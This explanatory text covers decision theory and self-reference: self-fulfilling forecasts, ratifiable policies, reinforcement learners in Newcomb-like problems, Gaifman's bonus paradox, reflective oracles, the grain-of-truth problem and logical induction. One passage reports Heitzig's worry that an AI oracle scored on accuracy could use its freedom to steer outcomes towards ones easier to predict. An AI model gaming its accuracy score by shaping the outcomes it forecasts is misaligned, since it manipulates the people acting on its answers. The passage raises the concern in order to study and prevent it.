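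Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass every such test and still be as inaccurate as possible. In a simple case, an event always happens with the probability that the forecaster announces. Every forecast is correct, but a forecast of 1/2 makes the outcome a coin toss, while a forecast of 1 makes the event certain. A forecaster who announces 1/2 has no reason to change, because the outcomes match the forecast. Ratifiable policies have the same weakness in Newcomb's problem.

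### Monotonicity picks one solution

Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and customers in a bank run are trackers. A higher forecast tends to lower the outcome among hermits, as in the election above, and to raise it among trackers, where any of several forecasts may come true.

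Suppose the reaction is a function f from [0, 1] to itself that never decreases, so f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y. The Knaster–Tarski theorem then guarantees a solution to f(x) = x, even if f is not continuous. The smallest solution is m, the greatest number that is no larger than any x with f(x) ≤ x.

1. For every such x we have m ≤ x, and so f(m) ≤ f(x) ≤ x.
2. So f(m) is also no larger than any such x. Since m is the greatest number with that property, f(m) ≤ m.
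3. Applying f to both sides gives f(f(m)) ≤ f(m). So f(m) is itself one of the numbers x, and therefore m ≤ f(m).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give f(m) = m. Every other fixed point is also one of the numbers x, so m is the smallest.

The proof uses only the order of the numbers, so it works in any *complete lattice*, an ordered collection in which every subcollection has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. For example, the subsets of a given set, ordered by inclusion, form one.

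*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) applies the theorem to a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will react to the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, though 0.8 is unstable because a small error would push the outcome further away. If the oracle chose one of them, it would decide the founder's future on grounds that were not part of her question. Heitzig worries that an AI system scored on accuracy could learn to use this freedom, for example to favour outcomes that are easier to predict.

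He therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle reports the set C. A first idea is to require only that f(C) belong to C, but this is too weak. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both qualify and have nothing in common, so there is no smallest answer, and the useless answer "somewhere between 0 and 1" always qualifies. Heitzig instead requires

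C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

If readers narrow the answer to any part of C and act on that, the resulting probability is still in C. Conversely, every probability in C results from some such reading. Enlarging C keeps all its existing subsets, so it cannot remove any probability that readers could already bring about. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore gives a smallest C that meets both conditions, whatever f is.

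To compute the smallest solution, we start with the empty set, which stands for a refusal to answer, and repeatedly add the reaction to every subset of the set so far. Heitzig works this out for one version of the startup, in which the probability of success is 0.4 if the oracle refuses to answer. The first values are 0.40, 0.31 and 0.27, and they continue down towards 0.1. The smallest solution contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, and some isolated points above that. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts below 0.8 and moves away from it. The calculation may need infinitely many steps, but Heitzig also gives a rounded version that always ends.

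If the oracle must report an interval, and reactions to a range always stay within the range of reactions to its members, the answer is simpler to describe. It runs from the outcome after a refusal to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated questioning would reach from there. That would be 0.1 to 0.4 here, but Heitzig's startup breaks the condition because vague answers unsettle the founder, and this produces the isolated points. He also offers a more even-handed rule, which includes every self-fulfilling forecast and gives 0.10 to 0.90.

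The method takes the choice away from the oracle, but someone still has to choose between these rules. The smallest solution also depends heavily on what would happen after a refusal, and nobody can check the oracle's estimates of the reactions to reports it never makes. A guaranteed answer may also contain very little information. For example, the answer for Ismael's box, which shows red after the forecast "green" and green after "red", is "red or green".

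### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues ask whether an agent would find a ratifiable policy by trial and error. Their agents keep an estimated value for each action, adjust it after each payoff, and usually take the action with the highest estimate. They have no model of the predictor or of themselves. Bell and colleagues study this because trained systems can face such problems. A self-driving car may learn from trials that mix careful and less careful driving that careful driving works better, but once other drivers know that such cars are always careful, they may start cutting in.

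If such an agent's policy converges and its payoff estimates become accurate, the limit must be ratifiable. Otherwise the agent would eventually find that another action was better and move away from that policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that keeps trying both actions can therefore converge only to taking both boxes. An agent that stops exploring may settle on taking one box, because it no longer learns that taking both would pay more.

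The theorem does not guarantee that the policy converges. The commonly used ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and explores otherwise, with ε falling towards zero. In Death in Damascus, this agent can never choose each city with probability one half, so its policy never converges. Switching cities does not help, because Death always knows which city the agent currently favours. With ε at 0.01, the agent's average payoff is about 0.2 instead of 5.

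A softmax agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is a "temperature" that falls over time, so its probabilities vary smoothly. Bell and colleagues simulated this agent in the version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo is worth 5. It reliably learned to choose Aleppo with probability 2/3, provided the temperature fell slowly enough.

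They then constructed a problem that defeats the softmax agent too, which they call the Repellor Problem. It has three actions in a cycle, with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃. The average payoff of action i is

πᵢ₊₁ + 4 · 13³ · πᵢ · (π₁ − 1/4)(π₂ − 1/4)(π₃ − 1/4),

where action 1 follows action 3, and the second term counts only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The only ratifiable policy gives each action probability 1/3. But suppose that the agent is slightly off, with probabilities 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The actions then pay about 2.00, 1.84 and 1.80. The most likely action pays best, so the agent takes it even more often and moves further from the ratifiable policy. If one probability falls below 1/4, the second term disappears and each action pays the probability of the next one in the cycle. An agent that mostly takes action 1 then finds that action 3 pays best, and after that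 action 2. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely never converges.

That problem is artificial, but Bell and colleagues suspect the same of a much more ordinary one, in which the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the agent's own probabilities. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In simulations, ε-greedy agents switched between the three actions in longer and longer cycles, though Bell and colleagues haven't proved that this continues forever. One alternative is to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Earlier work usually finds that such learners converge to the best policy among those they consider, which in Newcomb's problem would be taking one box.

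### A bonus for choosing irrationally

Mixing solves Death in Damascus because the payoffs depend continuously on the policy, but it does not solve a puzzle by the philosopher Haim Gaifman. Koons (1992), in the introduction to *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*, gives a version in which Columna may take box A, which is empty, or box B, which holds $100. Rowena promises Columna a $1,000 bonus if Columna chooses irrationally. Both are ideal reasoners, Rowena always keeps her promises, and both know all this.

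1. Suppose that taking A is irrational. Then A brings $1,000, which is $900 more than B, so taking A is rational.
2. Suppose that taking A is not irrational. Then A brings nothing and B brings at least $100, so taking A is irrational.

Taking A is therefore irrational if and only if it isn't. This has the same form as X ↔ ¬X, which no sentence satisfies. The "evil" problems for modal UDT also reward an agent for departing from a standard, but that standard is well defined because it is what one particular program does. An agent running that program gets the lower payoff. In Gaifman's puzzle the standard is rationality, which changes with whatever the agent has most reason to do.

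Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, uses slightly different numbers. Adam can take one box for $10 or two boxes for $20, and an irrational choice earns him another $100. Adam may conclude that he can't earn the bonus by reasoning, ignore it, and take both boxes. But if taking both is now the only rational choice, taking one box is irrational and should earn the bonus. Gaifman compares this to the Strengthened Liar. If we try to avoid the paradox by declaring "this sentence is not true" neither true nor false, then the sentence is not true, which is what it states.

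Gaifman answers that Adam can't use the bonus condition as a reason. Adam still believes that one box is worse than two, but he can't infer that taking one box would earn $100, so he takes both and gets $20. The condition still has meaning for other people. If Adam takes one box on a whim, while believing it is the worse choice, he has acted irrationally and receives the bonus, probably to his surprise. Gaifman compares the condition to the sentence "There is a finch in the garden, but Moore does not believe it", which anyone except Moore can assert coherently.

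One objection is that the game is inconsistent, since Adam maximises his winnings if and only if he doesn't. Gaifman replies that this follows only if Adam can use the promise to win the $100 by reasoning, and he can't. Both options are still available, and $20 is still more than $10. Others suggested that Adam should toss a coin, since neither choice seems better. But tossing a coin is then a third option, and if it is rational, it earns no bonus and averages only $15, less than the $20 from taking both boxes.

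Gaifman draws a general rule, the acyclicity principle, that an agent's reasons for choosing an action may refer to the action and its results, but not to the agent's choosing of it. He thinks the rule follows from what it is to have a reason, and that the paradox only reveals it. In support, he reverses the promise so that Adam gets $100 for acting *rationally*. Adam takes both boxes and gets the bonus, but the bonus gives him no extra incentive. If he paid someone $11 to open the second box, which holds $10, he would be acting irrationally and would lose the bonus.

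In a more realistic case, Eve is inclined to lend money to Clive, but Cassandra, an expert with a good record, advises against it and predicts that Eve will lend it anyway. Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 and her own 0.2, which makes the loan worth −0.86 on her scale. Refusing would make Cassandra's prediction false. If that lowered Cassandra's weight to 0.7, the loan would be worth 0.36 and Eve should make it. But making it would make the prediction true and raise the weight above 0.8, so she should refuse. Gaifman breaks the loop by not counting Eve's choice as evidence about the expert advising her on it. Eve therefore keeps the weight at 0.8 and refuses.

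Koons takes the contradiction more seriously. His dissertation, *Analogues of the Liar Paradox in Systems of Epistemic Logic* (1987), argues that such puzzles are genuine paradoxes because principles of rationality that game theorists take for granted are inconsistent as naively stated. In his book, he offers a context-dependent solution that builds partly on Gaifman's work.

Gaifman's diagnosis explains why Adam can't plan to win the bonus. It also supports a claim by the philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn that an agent who is still deliberating can't use probabilities for its own choice. But an agent needs those probabilities to test whether a policy is ratifiable. Everitt and colleagues need them too, and require every action to have a positive probability, since an agent can't otherwise treat the action as evidence. Gaifman would let the traveller in Damascus choose to toss a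 coin, because he regards the choice as already made and the toss as a way to carry it out. He also allows reasons that concern what someone else believes about the choice, but it's less clear whether that exception covers Death's prediction, which the choice can no longer affect.

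## Oracles that answer questions about programs that consult them

No program that always halts can correctly forecast a program that consults the forecast and does the opposite. Games raise the same difficulty when the players can predict each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs that know each other's source code. If the second predicts that the first will show heads, the second shows tails. But if the first predicts that, it shows tails too, so no pair of actions is consistent with both players predicting correctly and playing to win.

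Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that giving the players a halting oracle doesn't help. The oracle can predict ordinary programs, but it can't in general predict programs that use a halting oracle, which the players would now be. They therefore define a different oracle, which answers questions about the programs that consult it and avoids contradiction by answering some of those questions at random.

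### The definition

The programs may toss coins and call the oracle O. A query (T, h, p) consists of a program T, its input h and a threshold p. The input is a history, such as the moves so far in a game, and p is a fraction from 0 to 1. Roughly, O answers whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than p when given h.

Suppose that T halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1. Let x be the probability that it outputs 1 when it runs with O. The oracle is *reflective* if it answers all such queries as follows:

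- If x > p, O answers 1.
- If x < p, O answers 0.
- If x = p, O may answer 1 with any probability.

Each call uses fresh randomness, so O may answer the same boundary question differently the next time.

A program that sometimes runs forever needs a more general rule. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives one for any number of possible outputs. With two outputs, let x₁ and x₀ be the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0, which may now add up to less than 1. There must be a number q, with x₁ ≤ q ≤ 1 − x₀, such that O answers 1 if p < q and 0 if p > q, and may randomise if p = q. In effect, O divides the missing probability between the two outputs. If T never halts, q can be anything from 0 to 1, so the answers don't reveal whether T halts.

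A program can use O to find q to any precision. It queries O about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. If a threshold equals q, the answer may be random, but either answer leaves q at one end of the remaining interval.

### The program that reverses its forecast

Now consider a program that asks O about itself and returns the opposite of the answer:

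```
def M():
    return 1 - O(M, 0.5)
```

This example involves no history. Let x be the probability that M returns 1, and r the probability that O answers 1. The code makes M return the opposite of O's answer, so x = 1 − r.

1. If x > 1/2, O always answers 1, so M always returns 0 and x = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If x < 1/2, O always answers 0, so M always returns 1 and x = 1, which is also a contradiction.
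3. If x = 1/2, O may answer at random. With r = 1/2, everything is consistent.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this question with a fair coin toss, and M returns 0 and 1 equally often. If M asks about a threshold of 0.9 instead, the same argument gives x = 0.9, so O answers 1 10 per cent of the time. Anyone can use O to confirm that x lies between 0.89 and 0.91, but a question with the threshold at exactly 0.9 gets a random answer.

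If M returns the oracle's answer unchanged, the equation is x = r, and there are three solutions: M always returns 1, always returns 0, or returns each half the time. Any particular oracle gives one of these, but the definition doesn't determine which.

### A probability in place of truth

Christiano had already worked on a similar idea for sentences. In 1936, Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent formal language that can express arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true".

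In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. They consider a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. It has to satisfy a reflection principle for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So P assigns probability 1 to every true statement that one of its own values lies strictly between two bounds. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2".

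1. If P(G) < 1/2, P is certain of this, so it is certain of G and P(G) = 1. This is a contradiction.
2. If P(G) > 1/2, P is certain of that, so it gives G probability 0. This is also a contradiction.
3. So P(G) = 1/2, and "P(G) < 1/2" has probability 1/2 as well.

P is certain that its value for G lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and within any narrower bounds around 1/2, but it gives even odds on whether the value is below 1/2. The principle needs strict inequalities. If it also covered exact values, P would have to be certain that P(G) = 1/2. It would then give probability 0 to "P(G) < 1/2", and therefore to G, which contradicts P(G) = 1/2.

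MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The language still can't define truth exactly, but it can describe its own probabilities to any precision. As with reflective oracles, a fixed-point theorem shows that a suitable P exists without giving a way to compute it.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The difficulty in proving that O exists is that its answers depend on what the programs do, which depends on its answers. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate oracle by two infinite lists. One gives the probability r of the answer 1 for every query, and the other gives a value e for every program, meant as its probability of returning 1. From any candidate, two rules produce a set of revised candidates:

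- The revised r is 1 where e > p, 0 where e < p, and any number from 0 to 1 where e = p.
- The revised e comes from looking one step ahead in the program. After an ordinary step, it is the value of the program's next state. After a coin toss or an oracle call, it is the average of the values of the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If the program has halted, it is the output.

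A reflective oracle is a candidate that is among its own revisions. The answer jumps from 0 to 1 as e rises past p, but every probability is allowed when e equals p, which fills the gap. Kakutani's theorem, which also showed that ratifiable policies exist, covers maps of this kind, and Ky Fan's extension to infinitely many dimensions guarantees a fixed point.

The proof works for programs that may not halt because it looks only one step ahead. A tiny change in the oracle's answers can cause a large jump in the probability that a program ever halts, but the average over the next step changes smoothly. The tradeoff is that the proof guarantees only that e lies between x₁ and 1 − x₀.

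For a finite list of queries, there is a more elementary proof that uses an ordinary game, provided that the programs make only queries on the list and no program makes more than some fixed number of calls. Each query has its own player, who chooses 0 or 1. Choosing 0 gives a payoff of p, and choosing 1 gives an average payoff equal to the probability that the program returns 1. At an equilibrium, the player therefore chooses 1 if that probability is above p and 0 if it is below, as a reflective oracle would. Further players copy these choices so that a program that repeats a query can get independent answers. Any method for finding equilibria of the game also finds the oracle's answers, so a program can compute them in this restricted case.

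### Agents that consult the oracle

Let W(a) be a program that returns the payoff if the agent takes action a, which is 0 or 1. We scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. W may contain other agents, so running it could start an endless loop in which each agent simulates the others. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this by defining a program E, which returns 1 with probability

(W(1) − W(0) + 1)/2

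and 0 otherwise. On average this is above 1/2 exactly if action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent itself is a single oracle call, O(E, 1/2), so it takes the better action and may randomise if the two are equally good. In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the ten. The scaled payoffs are 1 and 0.5, so E returns 1 with probability 0.75, and the agent takes the ten. Since the agent makes only one call, it always halts, and other programs can call it safely.

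Two such agents can play Matching Pennies. Let 1 stand for heads, and let s and t be the probabilities that the first and second player show heads. E returns 1 with probability t for the first player and with probability 1 − s for the second, who wants the coins to differ.

1. If t > 1/2, the first player always shows heads. The second then always shows tails, so t = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If t < 1/2, the first player always shows tails. The second then always shows heads, so t = 1, which is a contradiction.
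3. So t = 1/2. The second player randomises only if 1 − s = 1/2, which gives s = 1/2.

This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. All the randomness comes from the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When agents of this kind play a game, their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries reflectively. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. Game theory usually starts from a list of players, but here the other players are parts of the program W, like the rest of the environment.

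The agents follow causal decision theory, because W(a) changes the agent's own action and holds everyone else's fixed. Like other causal agents, they therefore defect against exact copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. A reflective oracle lets agents predict one another consistently, but it doesn't determine which counterfactual they should use.

### The grain-of-truth problem

These agents know exactly which programs they are playing against, whereas in 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who are uncertain about each other's strategies. Each player starts with prior probabilities for the others' possible strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule as the game goes on, and always chooses a best response to its current beliefs. If the same game is repeated forever and each prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the others' actual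 strategies, the players eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

This condition is hard to meet because the other players respond to their own priors. We need a class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face.

Wyeth and colleagues describe a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from Kalai and Lehrer. Each strategy cooperates up to some round and defects from then on, but it starts defecting permanently sooner if either player defects before that round. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 50 may do best to start in round 49, and that strategy is also in the class. But the class excludes tit for tat and all other ways of playing. The class of all possible strategies is too large for a useful prior. The class of computable strategies is small enough,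 but no computable prediction rule can give weight to all of them, so the best responses may fall outside that class.

The solution is to take all strategies that a program can compute with one fixed reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy, and Wyeth and colleagues prove two further facts about it:

- It contains a mixture ζ of its own members. For each strategy π in the class there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives any sequence of moves at least c times the probability that π gives it.
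- It contains a best response to any opponents in the class, because the player can use the oracle to compare its actions, including when two are exactly tied.

The program for ζ needs its own finished predictions in its calculation. To get them, it obtains its own source code by the recursion theorem and asks the oracle about that code instead of running it. If every player uses ζ as its belief about each of the others, the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem hold, so for any ε > 0, play eventually comes close to an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care mainly about the current round eventually show heads about half the time.

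This is surprising, since a Bayesian player always has a best response that doesn't randomise. In 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet four natural conditions at once in games like this one. One condition is that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randising strategy plays with more than some fixed probability. The oracle's class breaks this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic program is on the list, so in at least one round it makes a move that this strategy never makes.

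Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. If we change every payoff by a tiny random amount, two actions are almost never exactly tied, so rational players don't randomise. In Matching Pennies they then can't learn to predict each other, because each would exploit the other's predictable moves. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. The way the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that don't halt can also affect the players' beliefs and make two actions exactly equal in value. The reply is sound, but it means the theorem doesn't cover players whose payoffs do vary in Foster and Young's way.

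The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, announced in 2016 that Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had solved the grain-of-truth problem. Leike and Taylor also co-wrote the later paper, which says that the 2016 paper neither stated nor proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly. The 2016 paper concentrated on the harder case in which the players don't know the rules of the game either. Bayesian players may then never learn enough, because they believe exploring is too dangerous. An alternative is Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as though it were real, and then draws again. For any ε > 0, the probability that such a player is within ε of a best response approaches 1, even if the players don't know at first that anyone else exists.

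### Computing an oracle in the limit

No program can replace a reflective oracle, even if the program can toss coins. Suppose a program without an oracle always halted and gave a reflective oracle's answers with the right probabilities. Given any program text, we could ask whether that program returns 1 with probability above 1/2, estimate the probability of the answer 1 by going through the possible coin tosses, and round the estimate to 0 or 1. This procedure would always halt and correctly predict the output of every deterministic program that returns 0 or 1, which is impossible.

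However, some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*. This means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to each of the oracle's answer probabilities, although we never know how close the current guess is. Wyeth and colleagues extend a construction from the 2016 paper:

1. List all queries in some order. A table at stage k gives answer probabilities for the first k queries, as multiples of 1/2ᵏ.
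2. Run the programs in those queries for up to k steps each, using the table as the oracle. Reject the table if its answers conflict with the outputs so far.
3. Extend the table to stage k + 1 by adding the next query and changing each earlier answer by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.
4. If no extension passes the test, go back and try another table.

The construction relies on the fixed-point proof, which guarantees that a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's answers gives a passing table at every stage, so the search can always continue. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search returns to any given stage only finitely often. The tables it finally keeps converge to a reflective oracle.

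With such an oracle, the strategies that converge to equilibrium in unknown games are also limit-computable. Limit-computability alone does not make them practical, since even the halting problem is limit-computable. We can guess that a program runs forever and change the guess if it stops. The search for an oracle may likewise revise an answer that has looked settled for a very long time, and nothing signals which revision is the last.

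### A predictor among its own hypotheses

*Solomonoff induction* is an idealised method for predicting a sequence of bits by combining the forecasts of all programs that could generate it, giving more weight to shorter programs. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) considered it a fundamental flaw that the method can't learn environments containing other systems as powerful as itself. The predictor isn't computable, so it isn't one of the programs it considers. Giving every program a stronger deterministic oracle doesn't help, because the best predictor for the larger class then needs an even stronger one.

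With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to the class it predicts. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows how this helps when only part of a sequence follows a rule. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits may be anything. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had earlier shown that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule. An adversary who chooses the odd bits based on the predictor's forecasts can keep its forecasts uncertain for infinitely many even bits.

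The reflective predictor does learn the rule:

1. Define a hypothesis that follows the rule for the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits.
2. A program with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so the hypothesis is in the predictor's class.
3. For some number of bits B, which depends on the length of the rule's description, the predictor therefore gives every sequence at least 1/2ᴮ times the probability that the hypothesis gives it.
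4. On the odd bits the two forecasts are identical and cancel out. If the sequence obeys the rule, the hypothesis gives each even bit probability 1. The product of the predictor's probabilities for all the even bits is therefore at least 1/2ᴮ.

If B is 100, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times. Its forecasts for the even bits approach certainty no matter how an adversary chooses the odd ones. Step 2 fails for the ordinary predictor because the programs in its class cannot access its forecasts. Kusum extends the result to rules that only set upper and lower limits on the probability of the next bit. The forecasts then approach the permitted range with probability 1.

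Kusum also proves that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence, meaning that whenever the predictor keeps making forecasts in some range, the average outcome for those forecasts approaches the average forecast. Suppose that each bit is 1 if the predictor gave 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Calibration rules out forecasts that stay well below 1/2, because each would be followed by a 1, and forecasts that stay well above 1/2, because each would be followed by a 0. The forecasts therefore tend to 1/2, like the output of the program that reverses its forecast, and although they are calibrated, they don't help predict any individual bit.

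Copying the predictor's forecasts is enough to build many hypotheses in the class. Kusum constructs a modified predictor for which copying is enough to build all of them, but leaves open whether the original predictor has this property. At certain reserved histories, the modified predictor's forecast encodes what some hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis gives probability v, the forecast is 1/3 + v/3, so anyone can recover v from it. No sequence passes through more than one reserved history, so the change lowers the probability of any sequence by at most a factor of 3.

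Wyeth and colleagues also apply their class of strategies to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own later moves instead of planning them. Earlier work assumed that this agent's policy was among the policies it considered, but gave no class of policies for which this was true. The strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues treat each hypothesis as a whole universe that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. Their prior covers every computable universe and favours simple ones. Their reflective universal inductor uses a reflective oracle so that the hypotheses can also include universes containing such agents. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent treats its own action as evidence of what similar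 agents will do. It can therefore cooperate with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas a causal agent with the same kind of oracle defects.

### Which oracle?

All these results hold for any reflective oracle, but different oracles can lead to different behaviour. The coordination game from the discussion of ratifiable policies pays two players 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Each of its three ratifiable policies gives a Nash equilibrium, so for each policy there is a reflective oracle that makes two causal agents follow it. Depending on the oracle, the agents get 2, 1 or 2/3 on average, although their programs and their knowledge of the game are the same. Nothing in the definition of a reflective oracle requires it to produce the best equilibrium. Heitzig objected to the same freedom in a forecaster that can choose among several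 self-fulfilling forecasts.

Reflective oracles can differ even more on programs that never halt, because an oracle can assign any output probabilities to them. Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability distribution over sequences, however complicated, is computable with some reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are therefore not even limit-computable. The ordinary computable distributions are computable with every reflective oracle, but nobody knows whether any other distributions are.

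The players must also share one oracle, since a reflective oracle answers questions only about programs that consult that same oracle. In the coordination game, if one player's oracle favours *a* and the other's favours *b*, both get nothing. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for people. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption is less of a problem for an agent that only predicts itself and its environment, because it can use one oracle for both. Separate players could converge on the same answers by each running the same search for a limit-computable oracle, but they would first have to agree on the search program and the order in which it lists the queries.

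## Agents that learn to predict themselves

A reflective oracle gives an agent consistent predictions of itself, but no program can compute one. A program can still learn to predict itself approximately, by assigning probabilities to statements about its own behaviour and improving those probabilities with experience. The agent can then use these learned expectations instead of the proofs that earlier agents relied on.

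### Prices in place of proofs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from uncertainty that thinking alone could remove. Suppose we know the program a computer is using to work out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd. We need no further observations to determine the output, but we still don't know it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires any consequence of a statement to be at least as probable as the statement itself. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so we would have to be certain of all of them from the start.

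Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ), from 0 to 1 dollar, for a share in each sentence φ. The share is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A slow theorem prover publishes one theorem after another, and traders buy and sell at the posted prices. Each trader is a program that computes its trades in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

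Take the sentences "the nth digit of π is a 7", and suppose that no efficient program can predict the digits better than chance. If the price stayed near 20 cents, a trader who kept selling would gain about 10 cents a share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit. The condition rules this out, so the price has to approach 10 cents. Prices can also become accurate before the theorem prover finds a proof. If an efficient program writes out a list of programs that all halt, the inductor learns to give "the nth program halts" a probability near 1 by day n, even if that program would take far longer than n days to run.

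PA can't prove its own consistency, but a logical inductor can learn to trust PA from experience. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the claim that no PA proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction approaches 1. The probability it assigns to the claim that no PA proof of any length does so approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1. This does not solve Troll Bridge, where the agent refuses to cross because of a proof.

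### A sentence about its own price

The inductor is a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe the probabilities it assigns, and it learns to assign probabilities to those sentences too. Suppose an efficient program lists a sentence φₙ for each day n. If the probability the inductor assigns to φₙ on day n is inside or outside a given range by a sufficient margin, the inductor becomes nearly certain of that on the same day. The required margin shrinks towards zero over time, but there is no guarantee for probabilities closer to a bound than that.

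The inductor avoids paradox because of that gap. For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that is true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) < 1/2.

1. If the price of χₙ on day n is 40 cents, the sentence is true, and a buyer gains 60 cents a share.
2. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, and a seller gains 60 cents a share.
3. A trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones would therefore profit without limit unless the price approached 1/2.

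Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ approaches 1/2. A trader who bought at every price below 1/2 and sold at 1/2 or above would make at least 50 cents a share every day, so they exclude it by requiring a trader's purchases to vary continuously with the price. A trader who buys below 1/2 and sells above it must then do neither at some price in between. The price gets so close to 1/2 that no efficient trader can predict whether it will fall above or below. Its last digits decide whether χₙ is true, whereas a reflective oracle answers this kind of question at random.

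The same sentences limit how far the inductor should trust its later prices. Normally, its probability for a sentence is at least about 95 per cent on the assumption that it will later give that sentence at least 95 per cent. Now take a sentence that is true exactly if its price on some later day is below 1/2. The inductor correctly gives this sentence a probability near 0 on the assumption that the later price will be exactly 1/2, but roughly 1/2 on the assumption that the later price will be extremely close to 1/2.

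To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues combine the traders into one, with a limit on what each can lose. They then define a rule that takes any list of prices, raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, lowers it by the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The trades vary continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's theorem the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost 1 dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain. A brute-force search finds prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most 1 dollar over all days.

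Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is an ordinary program. But it is guaranteed to behave well only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical".

### Prices for an action that the agent avoids

A logical inductor doesn't choose actions, but the obvious way to build an agent from one is to use its prices to compute each action's expected payoff, then take the action with the highest. An agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day would evaluate the ten by dividing the price of "I take the ten and get 10" by the price of "I take the ten".

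The two sentences are provably equivalent, so their prices must approach each other. But if the agent always takes the five, both prices may approach zero while one remains ten times the other. With prices of 0.0001 and 0.001, the agent gives itself only a 10 per cent chance of getting 10 dollars if it takes the ten. If it expects to get nothing in the other cases, it values the ten at 1 dollar and takes the five. Both shares then turn out to be worthless, in line with their low prices. The convergence of the prices therefore doesn't ensure that the agent values the ten correctly.

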